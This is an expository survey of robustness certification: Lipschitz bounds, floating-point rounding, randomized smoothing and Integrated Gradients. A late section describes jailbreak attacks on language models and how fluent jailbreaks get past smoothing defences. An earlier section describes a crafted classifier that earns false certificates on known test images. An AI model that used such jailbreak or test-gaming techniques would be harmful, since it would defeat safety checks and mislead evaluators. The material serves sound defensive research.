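Power iteration starts with a vector, here (1, 1), and measures how much the matrix stretches it. The result has length √5 and the vector has length √2, so the first estimate is 1.5811. Repeatedly multiplying by the matrix and its transpose turns the vector into (4, 1), then (16, 1), then (64, 1). The vector gets closer to the direction of greatest stretch but never reaches it, so every estimate is below the true value of 2.

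*Gram iteration* works on the matrix instead. It multiplies the matrix's transpose by the matrix and repeats this on the result. Each step squares the operator norm. The method then computes the *Frobenius norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the operator norm. Taking one square root for each step undoes the squaring. In the example, the successive matrices have diagonals (2, 1), (4, 1), (16, 1) and (256, 1). After two steps, the Frobenius norm is √257, or about 16.03, and two square roots reduce it to about 2.0010.

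| Steps | Norm, power iteration | Radius | Norm, Gram iteration | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5811 | 0.6325 | 2.2361 | 0.4472 |
| 1 | 1.9554 | 0.5114 | 2.0305 | 0.4925 |
| 2 | 1.9971 | 0.5007 | 2.0010 | 0.4998 |
| 3 | 1.9998 | 0.50005 | 2.000002 | 0.4999995 |

Every radius from power iteration is too large, unlike those from Gram iteration, which are all safe. The error is much larger with a poor starting vector. Starting from (0, 1), power iteration returns a norm of 1 at every step, which makes the radius twice as large as the correct one.

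*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) introduced the second method and proved that every step gives an upper bound. Gram iteration also converges much faster than power iteration, which can be very slow when the matrix's largest and second-largest stretch factors are close. In the paper's comparison, Gram iteration reached the limit of the machine's accuracy in fewer than 12 steps, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. However, each step of Gram iteration takes more work, because it multiplies whole matrices instead of a matrix and a vector.

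About 12 steps are enough whatever the gap, because a matrix with 512 rows has at most 512 stretch factors, none larger than the norm. In the worst case they are all equal, and the bound after 12 steps is 512^(1/8192) times the norm, or 0.08% too large. With no steps, the bound is the Frobenius norm, which could be too large by a factor of √512, or about 23. In the networks that Murray tested, it was 4 to 16 times too large for each hidden layer. Multiplied over all the layers, these errors would have inflated L by a factor of at least 10,000 and made every certificate useless.

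### Flaws in an existing certifier

The three flaws in Leino and colleagues' certifier appear even in tiny networks. Tobler and colleagues reproduced each one with only two or three weights:

| Flaw | Smallest example | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Tied scores | Scores of 0 and 0 pass at every radius | Bug |
| Added 10^-9 | L is 0.0000189 instead of 0.00002 | Bug |
| Underflow | L is 0 for weights of about 10^-38 | Rounding |

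To find the highest-scoring rival, the check should skip only the winning class. The code skipped every class with the winning score, so when all the classes tied, there was no rival left to compare. An adversary who knows a network's weights can search for an input whose scores are all zero. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for classifiers of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images.

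The added 10^-9 had the most serious effect, since it caused the thousands of false certificates for the MNIST classifier with rescaled weights. More digits or more steps would not have helped, because the code converged to the wrong number.

Power iteration is a fourth weakness, in the method rather than the code, but it seems to have mattered little for networks that nobody had tampered with. Tobler and colleagues trained three classifiers with Leino and colleagues' method and compared the original certifier with their own, which uses Gram iteration. The original certified 95.76% of the MNIST images and theirs certified 95.74%. The difference was 0.05 percentage points for Fashion MNIST and 0.30 for CIFAR-10. Even if all the extra certificates were unsound, truncation error would have affected at most 30 images in 10,000 on any of the three datasets.

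### A verified certifier

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks mathematically whether code meets its specification. They specified that if the program certifies an output, no input within the given distance changes the class. Verifying the certifier is easier than verifying each network because the proof depends on the certifier's code, not the network's size.

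The program also has to bound the error from its own approximations. Exact fractions get longer with every multiplication, so the program truncates each matrix to 16 decimal places after every Gram step and adds the norm of the discarded part to the bound. Square roots are rarely exact fractions, so to approximate √x, the program starts with a guess r that is too large and repeatedly replaces it with the average of r and x/r. The average of two positive numbers whose product is x is never less than √x, so the program can stop at any point and still have an upper bound.

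Computing L took 17 minutes for the MNIST network, 20 minutes for Fashion MNIST and 19 hours for CIFAR-10, whose images are about four times as large. The computation is needed only once per network, and certifying an output then takes about 8 milliseconds. For MNIST, the certified share was only 1.72 points below the share of images that withstood several adversarial attacks, so the certifier missed few images that could have been robust.

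Even so, the proof covers only networks that compute in real numbers. Murray, one of the certifier's developers, later tested whether this limitation could produce false certificates.

### Rounding in the network itself

The bound L × ε usually overestimates how far the margin falls, and rounding errors in single precision are tiny, so the overestimate might have been large enough to cover them. Murray ran three searches for counterexamples on the networks from the earlier paper.

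The first search could choose any radius. It started from a test image, crossed the nearest decision boundary, and repeatedly halved the gap until it found two neighbouring inputs in different classes, one of them certified at a radius that included the other. Murray stopped after finding 30 counterexamples for each network. Their radii ranged from about 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6, and from about 0.0004 to 0.009 in half precision. These radii are too small to matter in practice, but the counterexamples prove that the method is unsound even though it is conservative.

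The second search used unaltered test images and the radii at which researchers normally evaluate these networks (0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10). For every certified image, it looked within the radius for another valid 8-bit image that the network placed in a different class. It found none, which suggests but does not prove that false certificates are rare in ordinary use.

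The third search used the crafted networks described earlier, in which a huge constant enters at the last hidden layer and cancels in the output layer. The constant was one million for MNIST, three million for Fashion MNIST and four million for CIFAR-10. The networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and the certifier's results barely changed. This time, the search refuted certificates at the standard radii:

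| Network | Refuted certificates | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 370 | 7.9% |

These counts are minimums, since the search may have missed some.

Using a larger Lipschitz constant would not prevent these failures, because rounding can make a network's output jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. For example, the function x + 1 has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in exact arithmetic. In single precision, the input 2^-24 gives exactly 1, while the next representable input gives 1 + 2^-23. The inputs differ by 2^-47, so the output changes 16,777,216 times as much as the input. A format with finitely many numbers does have a largest such ratio, but it is far too large to certify anything.

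### A check that allows for rounding

Murray's solution keeps the real-valued network's constant and, as described earlier, subtracts two error bounds from the slack: E₁ for the run at x and E₂ for the run at a neighbour. The input passes if

computed margin − L × ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

for every rival class.

The program computes the error bounds one layer at a time. If D is the largest possible error in a layer's input, the largest error in its output is

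α × D + β.

The factor α is slightly more than the layer's operator norm and accounts for errors from earlier layers. The term β covers new rounding errors. It is roughly the product of (n + 1) × u, the largest possible length of the layer's input, and the operator norm of the matrix whose entries are replaced by their absolute values. Here n is the number of inputs and u is the unit roundoff. For a layer with 128 inputs in single precision, (n + 1) × u is about 0.0000077. If the norm of the absolute-value matrix is 3 and the input's length is at most 10, the layer adds an error of at most about 0.00023. The first layer starts with D = 0 because the network receives its input exactly. The program also checks at each layer that no value can exceed the format's largest number, because overflow would invalidate the error bounds.

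Murray also sped up the norm calculation by running the Gram multiplications in ordinary double precision and using the dot-product bound to add their rounding errors to the result. For CIFAR-10 this took 19.5 seconds instead of 19 hours, and each layer's result matched the exact-fraction version to about ten digits.

Murray proved the method's theorems in Rocq, but the certifier is a separate Python program without a machine-checked proof. The proofs also assume the network follows the standard rounding rules. TensorFlow breaks one of these rules by replacing extremely small single-precision numbers with zero, so Murray ran the networks in different software and extended the theory to TensorFlow's behaviour on paper, not in Rocq.

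The new certifier rejected every false certificate from the three searches, and at the standard radii it certified nothing for the altered networks.

### What the allowance costs

The check also rejects some inputs that passed before. Murray measured how often this happens in six networks, and added a particle-physics dataset (HIGGS) and two versions of EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits. The table shows the share of test inputs that each check certifies.

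| Dataset | Radius | Real arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

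The last column uses a second run of the network in double precision. Comparing the two runs shows how large the rounding error at x is, and the second run gives the actual lengths of the intermediate values. The program can replace some of its worst-case assumptions with these measurements, plus a small allowance for rounding in the double-precision run. Doing so recovered between about half and four-fifths of the lost certificates. This method suits checks before release, when the extra run is practical.

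CIFAR-10 lost 2,722 of its 4,612 certificates because its images are long compared with the radius. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input, while L × ε grows with the radius. A CIFAR-10 image is about 207 times as long as its radius, and the rounding allowance averaged 109% of L × ε. The EMNIST network with 62 classes has the same hidden layers but lost only 1.16 percentage points, so network size does not explain the CIFAR-10 loss. An EMNIST image is about 35 times as long as its radius, and the rounding allowance averaged 8% of L × ε.

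The lost certificates may still have been true. The search at the standard radius had refuted none of the 2,722 for CIFAR-10, so most of the loss probably comes from loose error bounds.

Wider layers also increase the loss, because longer dot products accumulate more error. On HIGGS, widening the hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons raised the loss from 0.42 to 5.93 points. With measurements, it rose to at most 1.4 points.

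### Comparison with ERAN

Murray compared the certifier with ERAN, the only other public verifier Murray knew of that accounts for floating-point errors and handles networks of this size. ERAN's fastest method is GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics cards. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) tested GPUPoly on networks with up to about a million neurons.

GPUPoly bounds each neuron by straight lines and traces these bounds back to the input through a series of matrix multiplications in interval arithmetic. To allow for rounding in the network, it widens every product slightly. To cover a network that runs in single precision, it must also calculate in single precision, which makes its intervals very wide. Murray therefore also built a version that is more generous to GPUPoly. It calculates in double precision and widens each product by the single-precision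 error, but it is not sound because it does not fully account for errors in the additions.

The table gives the *verified accuracy* for the five image networks, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the tool certifies:

| Dataset | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, single precision | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly, generous version | GPUPoly, single precision |
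|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% | 90.46% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% | 0.00% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% | 0.00% |

On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly does better than Murray's certifier in real arithmetic but much worse once both allow for single-precision rounding. Murray attributes this reversal to GPUPoly widening every product, which accumulates through the network's width and depth, whereas the Lipschitz method adds one error term per layer. Murray's certifier was also faster, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop processor, while the generous version of GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card.

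The comparison is somewhat uneven. The two tools measure distance differently, and Murray gave GPUPoly a smaller region to verify, which should make its task easier. But all five networks were trained to have small Lipschitz constants, which favours Murray's method. The results therefore don't show which tool would do better on networks trained in other ways.

Neither tool lost any certificates to rounding in double precision, but neither could certify any input in half precision. Brau and colleagues raise a related concern about LipNeXt, a recent method that extends Lipschitz certification to networks with billions of parameters. LipNeXt uses reduced precision during training to save time, so whether its Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole process. Many chips multiply numbers in half precision but add the products in single precision, which reduces the error.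 Murray suggests certifying such networks by modelling this arithmetic.

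## Sampling and rounding in randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* builds a new classifier by adding noise to the input of an existing one, and certifies the new classifier rather than the original. The original can be any network of any size, and it doesn't need a small Lipschitz constant. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the standard theorem when no other certified method had worked on ImageNet, a large collection of full-sized photographs. However, no program can compute the certified classifier exactly.

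### The smoothed classifier

Let f be the original network, called the base classifier. For an input x, the *smoothed classifier* g returns the class that f is most likely to output when random noise is added to every pixel. The noise is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and each class's probability is taken over all possible noise.

Suppose f returns class A with probability p on noisy copies of x, and p is above 1/2. The theorem states that g returns A for every input closer to x than

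R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so with p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5 the radius is about 0.64.

Moving x by a distance d moves its cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. The proof relies on the overlap between the old and new clouds, which means that f's outputs on one limit its outputs on the other. In the worst case, a flat boundary perpendicular to the move separates class A from the rest, and the probability of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, this probability is 0.61 at d = 0.5 and reaches 1/2 at d = 0.64.

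Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed if p is all that is known about f. For a linear classifier, smoothing doesn't change the answers, and R is the exact distance to the boundary. For other classifiers, R can be much smaller than that distance. Cohen and colleagues constructed one for which g gives the same answer everywhere but R is as close to zero as they like.

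The theorem guarantees that the answer stays constant, but that answer may be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that an input an adversary has already altered can also receive a certificate, which then applies to the wrong answer. They warn that users may mistake a certificate for evidence that nobody has tampered with the input.

### From votes to a radius

Since p is an average over infinitely many noise values, the certifier has to estimate it. The procedure by Cohen and colleagues has four steps:

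1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common answer as class A.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p, which may exceed the true p with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return A and the radius that the bound gives. Otherwise, abstain.

The second step needs new copies because the class with the most votes in one sample may have received some of them by chance. The third step uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, which comes from the exact distribution of vote counts.

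If 90,000 of the 100,000 votes go to A, the lower bound on p is about 0.897. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.63, compared with 0.64 if p were known to be 0.9. With 900 votes out of 1,000, the bound drops to about 0.867 and the radius to 0.56. The program accounts for sampling error by certifying a smaller radius.

Even if all n votes go to A, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n), which is less than 1, so the radius is limited however robust g is. The table gives this limit for α = 0.001.

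| Votes, all for A | Lower bound on p | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.003σ |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.12, Cohen and colleagues certified 60% of the images as correct and robust at a radius of 0.25 but none at 0.5, because the ceiling was 3.81 × 0.12, or about 0.46. More noise raises the ceiling but makes the images harder to classify; the smoothed classifier got 83% of them right with σ = 0.12 but only 47% with σ = 1. More votes also raise the ceiling but take longer, and certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 votes already took 110 seconds.

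### The failure probability over a test set

The failure probability of 0.001 applies to each image separately. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, up to ten failures would be normal. If the failure rate were exactly 0.001 and the draws were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be above 99.99%. These failures can happen without an attack, and nobody can tell which certificates have failed.

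Cohen and colleagues certified 61% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.25 with σ = 0.25. Their formula for correcting this total gives 99.9% confidence that the true share is at least 60.8%.

A user who needs all 10,000 certificates to hold at once can set α to 10^-7 for each image. The chance of any failure is then at most 0.001, and the ceiling on the certified radius drops only from 3.81σ to 3.60σ. The drop is small because the bound depends on the logarithm of α. The guarantee requires the user to run the certifier only once per image, since repeating the run and keeping the largest radius would favour lucky samples.

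### Predicting with finitely many votes

The certificate covers g, but a program has to predict from a limited number of votes. In the earlier example, the bound was 0.897 and the radius was 0.63. At a distance of 0.6, the theorem still guarantees that A is the most probable class, but its probability may be only 0.526. A majority of 101 votes would then be against A about 30% of the time, even though the certificate is correct.

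Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure therefore abstains unless the winning class has a clear lead. With 100 votes split between two classes and α = 0.001, the winning class needs at least 67. The procedure then returns a class other than g(x) with probability at most 0.001. It abstained on 12% of unaltered ImageNet photographs with 100 votes and on 1% with 10,000.

An adversary can still force it to abstain by moving the input to a point where p is barely above 1/2. To prevent this, the certifier could guarantee that the probability of A stays well above 1/2. Requiring it to stay above 0.7 would reduce the radius in the example from 0.63 to 0.37.

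Claimed counterexamples need the same care, since a single lost vote doesn't show that g has changed its answer. Jin and colleagues reported a rounding attack on randomized smoothing, but Voráček and Hein (2022) could not reproduce it in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*. They write that the attack seems to have used simple majority votes and tried many candidates, so some of its successes could have come from unlucky sampling. They then found a much larger rounding problem.

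### Noise that reveals where it came from

Voráček and Hein's simplest example is a one-line classifier that takes a single number x and returns 1 if (x − a) + a equals x and 0 otherwise, where a is 210/255, or about 0.82. It always returns 1 in exact arithmetic, but in floating point the result depends on the last digits of x.

They smoothed this classifier with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples. The classifier returned 1 on essentially every noisy copy of a, and a simple confidence bound gave a certified radius of 1.26. The Clopper-Pearson bound gave 1.9, the largest radius possible with that many samples. But the classifier returned 1 on only 46% of the noisy copies of 0, so the smoothed classifier's answer at 0 is 0. The point 0 is 0.82 from a, well inside both radii.

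For example, let a be 0.824 on a machine that keeps three significant decimal digits. Noise between −1 and −0.1 comes in steps of 0.001, so adding it to a can give 0.012 or 0.013 but nothing in between. Adding noise to 0 can give 0.0123, because the sum needs no rounding. The classifier tests whether a noisy copy came from a by subtracting a and adding it back. For 0.0123, the subtraction rounds to −0.812, and adding 0.824 gives 0.012 instead of 0.0123, so this copy did not come from a.

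This breaks the step in the proof that relies on the clouds overlapping. In exact arithmetic, the two clouds in the example share about 41% of their probability. In floating point, many of the numbers produced by adding noise to 0 can never result from adding noise to a, so the certifier can't infer anything about them from the votes around a.

With images, rounding almost eliminates the overlap between the two sets of noisy copies. Voráček and Hein found that for σ = 1, most pixel values have another value within 2/255 such that a noisy copy of the first has at most a 99% chance of being a possible copy of the second. If half of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values change in this way, the chance that a noisy copy of the original could have come from the changed image is at most 0.99^1536, or about 0.0000002. In exact arithmetic, the two noise distributions would overlap by about 88%.

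### False certificates for a whole test set

Voráček and Hein used this to build a classifier that recognises noisy copies of particular stored images. It applies the one-line test to each pixel and returns 1 only if every pixel passes. With σ = 1, the certified radius at a stored image is 3.81. Yet raising 512 random pixel values by 1/255, which moves the image a total distance of less than 0.09, cut the share of noisy copies that passed to 20% or less.

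They then divided the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups and stored 1,000 test images with their correct groups. The resulting classifier returns the correct group for noisy copies of a stored image. For any other input, it uses only the first pixel value. The standard procedure certifies all 1,000 images as correct and robust at a radius of 3, although each has an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

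This attack uses a crafted model. A company that knew the test images in advance could combine this classifier with an ordinary network that handles all other inputs. A regulator testing the product would see excellent certificates for the test set and normal behaviour elsewhere. The construction needs only linear layers and ReLUs, so its architecture would not look unusual.

### Drawing the rounded result directly

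One possible repair is to prove that rounding errors can't change the base classifier's answer on any noisy copy. But for the deep networks that people usually smooth, Voráček and Hein estimate layer-by-layer Lipschitz bounds of 10^30 to 10^130, so even an error of 10^-8 is too large for such a proof. Another possible repair is to round each noisy image to a coarse grid, which removes the revealing digits. But a value close to the midpoint between two grid points can still round either way, and they estimate that about 14% of noisy ImageNet copies would contain such a value. The program that generates the normal noise also makes its own rounding errors.

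Image pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and Voráček and Hein avoid adding noise in floating point entirely. They place a rounding step in front of the base classifier, so that it receives only whole numbers in a limited range. They then certify the combination, which the theorem allows because it holds for any base classifier. After noise and rounding, a pixel has only finitely many possible values, and the probability of each is an integral that a program can compute to any accuracy. With σ = 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1, for example, a pixel keeps its original value with probability 0.63%.

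The program computes a table of these probabilities once, using high-precision arithmetic. For each pixel, it then draws a random 64-bit integer and looks up the corresponding change in the table. If the integer falls on the boundary between two entries, the program counts that copy as a vote against A. For 100,000 ImageNet-sized copies, the chance of this happening even once is below 0.000004.

The method assumes only a supply of fair coin flips. Computers use pseudo-random numbers instead, so Voráček and Hein recommend a cryptographically secure generator, whose output no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness. Rounding causes a related problem in computations that use noise to protect privacy, where it leaks private information.

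The table gives the time to certify one image.

| Dataset and number of votes | Standard method | Sound, shared noise | Sound, new noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
| ImageNet, 10,000 | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

With the same noise shared between images, the sound method needs almost no extra computation. Each certificate still fails with probability at most α, but several may now fail together. Cohen and colleagues' correction for a whole test set no longer applies because it assumes independent draws, but setting α to 10^-7 for each image still works.

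On three sets of ordinary CIFAR-10 models, the share of images certified at each radius was within one percentage point of the standard method's, sometimes above and sometimes below. For the one-line classifier, the certified radius fell from 1.26 to 0.6, too small to reach the counterexample. Voráček and Hein found no sign that rounding had produced false certificates for ordinary models, though they note that this doesn't prove there were none.

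Inputs that are not whole numbers need an extra step. The program can round the input to a grid, certify the rounded version, and subtract the distance between the two from the certified radius. For a CIFAR-10-sized image and a grid spacing of 0.001, this reduces the radius by at most about 0.028.

### Certificates for language models

Smoothing is much harder to apply to large generative models. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) says that drawing tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input is impractical for these models. It studies how the certified radius depends on the number of samples, but covers only changes to images.

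Text also needs a different kind of noise, such as replacing characters or hiding words. This noise is discrete, so it avoids the rounding problem that Voráček and Hein found. Most work on smoothing for text aims to stop *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request it should refuse.

The best-known method, SmoothLLM, makes several copies of a prompt, changes a random share of the characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the model's responses are harmful. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents its certificate, which applies to attacks that append a string of characters to a harmful request. The certificate assumes that the string is *k-unstable*, meaning that it stops working once at least k of its characters change. The probability that SmoothLLM changes at least k of them is then easy to calculate.

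Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any base classifier, and their method estimates p at the input being certified. The SmoothLLM certificate depends on an assumption about how the model responds to a string that the attacker chooses.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on the 7-billion-parameter models Llama 2 and Vicuna. The attacks' success rate fell as more characters changed, but it levelled off above zero. One fitted curve for Llama 2 started at about 30% and approached 1.3%, so no value of k makes the assumption true on that curve. Attacks that rely on persuasive wording survived character changes better than those that use meaningless strings.

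They assume instead that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k characters have changed. For Llama 2, they estimated that k = 6 is enough for ε = 0.05. Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and the defence changes 24. At least six of the changes fall in the attack string about 98% of the time, so each copy is safe with probability at least 0.93. With ten copies, the formula gives the defence a success probability above 99.99%.

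That figure is valid only if ε holds for every attack string, but the measured success rates are averages over many strings. If one string in twenty survived all changes and the others survived none, the average would still be 5%, but the vote would fail against one attack in twenty. An adversary would look for those strings. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that users need to remeasure ε for each model and type of attack.

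*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested jailbreaks written as ordinary, fluent text on six newer models. The average success rate was 13.33% without a defence and 15.17% with SmoothLLM. The success rate was 13.16% against erase-and-check, which deletes words from the end of a prompt and checks what remains. Erase-and-check's theorem covers attacks that add a limited number of words to a harmful request. These results don't contradict either defence's theorem, because fluent attacks don't meet the conditions, but they show how little the certificates cover.

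Another method changes copies of the text and then repairs them with operations such as paraphrasing. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, prove that the majority vote succeeds with high probability if each copy leads to a refusal often enough. For ten copies and 95% confidence, they require a refusal probability of at least 0.89. They call this bound tight, but 0.70 is enough by the exact binomial formula.

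Showing that an unknown attack meets the condition is harder. Lin and colleagues assume that the refusal probability rises by at least a fixed amount for each unit of disruption, and they call this amount a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on the rate of change, so it can't guarantee a minimum rise.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) return to estimating p from votes in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. Their method gives the model random selections of the prompt's tokens (words or parts of words) and hides the rest. It assumes that the attacker can't alter the fixed template around the user's text. The paper calls the result a "deterministic certificate", but the certificate relies on the Clopper-Pearson bound and so can fail with probability α.

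Let h be the probability that a random selection includes at least one edited token. Edits can affect only those selections, so p falls by at most h, and refusal keeps its majority if p − h > 1/2. The condition printed in the paper amounts to p > h, which is too weak. Suppose a prompt has three tokens, each selection contains two of them, and the model refuses unless the selection includes a certain trigger word. All three possible selections lead to a refusal, so p = 1. One edited token appears in two of the three selections, so h = 2/3 and the printed condition certifies the prompt against one edit. But changing one token to the trigger word flips two of the three votes. More samples would not fix this, because the mistake is in the formula.

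The method may still work well as a defence. Cheng and colleagues report that in tests it cut the success rate of one family of attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%, a result that doesn't depend on the certificate.

A certificate may also cover different text from what the user typed. *CluCERT* (2025) computes its radius on a filtered version of the input. To extend the guarantee to the original text, a user would need to know how much an edit to that text can change the filter's output.

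Even with the correct condition, a token certificate can cover only a few edits. For a 100-token prompt, certifying a single edit requires hiding more than half of the tokens, even if the vote is unanimous. Certifying 20 edits would require the model to detect a harmful request from at most three tokens at a time.

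## Integrated Gradients and the error of its numerical integral

Integrated Gradients is a widely used method for computing attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature contributed to an output. Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced it in 2017 and justified it with axioms. The axioms hold for an exact integral, but programs compute a finite sum, so the main error is truncation error.

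### The definition and its axioms

The *gradient* for a feature is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes. Multiplying each feature's value by its gradient gives a simple score, but this score fails when the output has levelled off. For example, a function might equal x up to x = 1 and stay at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the score is 0, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

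Integrated Gradients also uses the gradients at inputs along the way. The user picks a *baseline* x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method follows a straight line from the baseline to the input x and averages each feature's gradient along it. The score of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 1/2, and the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1.

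Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, review the axioms:

- *Sensitivity.* If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature's score is not zero. A feature that the function ignores scores zero.
- *Implementation invariance.* Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- *Completeness.* The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).
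- *Linearity.* The scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- *Symmetry.* Two interchangeable features with equal values and equal baseline values get equal scores.

Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that only *path methods*, which add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, always satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the rule about ignored features. They chose the straight-line path because it also satisfies symmetry. Their claim relied on a 2004 theorem by Friedman about sharing costs, in which higher demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom and colleagues pointed out that neural networks don't meet these conditions, since their outputs can go down as well as up. Friedman's theorem covers only paths on which no feature reverses direction, but in a neural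 network, a path with such reversals can satisfy the same four axioms.

For example, let F = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (0.5, 1). A path could raise x₁ to 1, then raise x₂ to 1, and finally lower x₁ to 0.5. The scores are −0.5 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, which add up to the change in output, 0.5. But x₁'s score is negative even though raising x₁ never lowers the output. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim about path methods by adding an axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*, which rules out such negative scores. They also cite Lerma and Lucas, who had earlier found other practical path methods that satisfy all the original axioms. These corrections affect only the claim of uniqueness. Integrated Gradients, computed exactly, still satisfies every axiom.

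### The sum that programs compute

A program divides the line into m equal steps and averages the gradients at m points. If it uses the far end of each step, the score is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)/m × [the sum of ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) for k = 1 to m].

Other programs take the gradient at the near end of each step or use the trapezoid rule. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026) points out that a single step from a zero baseline, with the gradient taken at the far end, gives the gradient times the input, the simple score that failed above.

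Sundararajan and colleagues recommended 20 to 300 steps, but practice varies more widely. *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for explaining weather forecasts that uses four steps by default to keep waiting times short. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of language models, used 512 steps for 123 of its 128 baselines and 2,048 for the other five.

Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Integrated Gradients* that implementation invariance, symmetry and linearity still hold when a finite sum with any number of steps replaces the integral, at least before rounding. A feature that the function ignores also still scores zero, because its gradient is zero at every point. But the finite sum can violate completeness and the first part of sensitivity.

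The *completeness gap* is the difference between the sum of the computed scores and F(x) − F(x′). Developers can measure it by running the network on the input x and the baseline x′. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (Swain and Singhi, 2024) reports that Sundararajan and colleagues advised adding steps until the gap is no more than 5% of the output difference.

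A two-line proof shows what the gap measures. Let g(α) be the network's output at position α on the line.

1. By the chain rule, the computed scores add up to the average of g′ at the m points.
2. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, F(x) − F(x′) is the integral of g′ from 0 to 1.

The gap is therefore the finite sum's error in estimating that integral, and it equals the sum of the errors in the individual scores. *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for smooth functions. It also holds for ReLU networks, because g is then continuous and piecewise linear.

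Because positive and negative errors can cancel in the sum, the gap is only a lower bound on the total error, as Swain and Singhi point out.

### Three small functions

The following examples use a zero baseline and the far end of each step.

For the product F = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the gradient for each feature is α, so the exact scores are 1/2 and 1/2. With m steps, each computed score is 1/2 + 1/(2m), and the gap is 1/m. With 50 steps, each score is 0.51 and the gap is 2%. The check works well here because the error shows up in the gap, which shrinks as the number of steps grows.

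For F = x₁² − x₂² at (1, 1), the exact scores are 1 and −1. With m steps, the computed scores are 1 + 1/m and −1 − 1/m. Each is off by 1/m, but the errors cancel when the scores are added, so the gap is zero. With a single step, the scores are 2 and −2, twice their correct size, and the check still passes.

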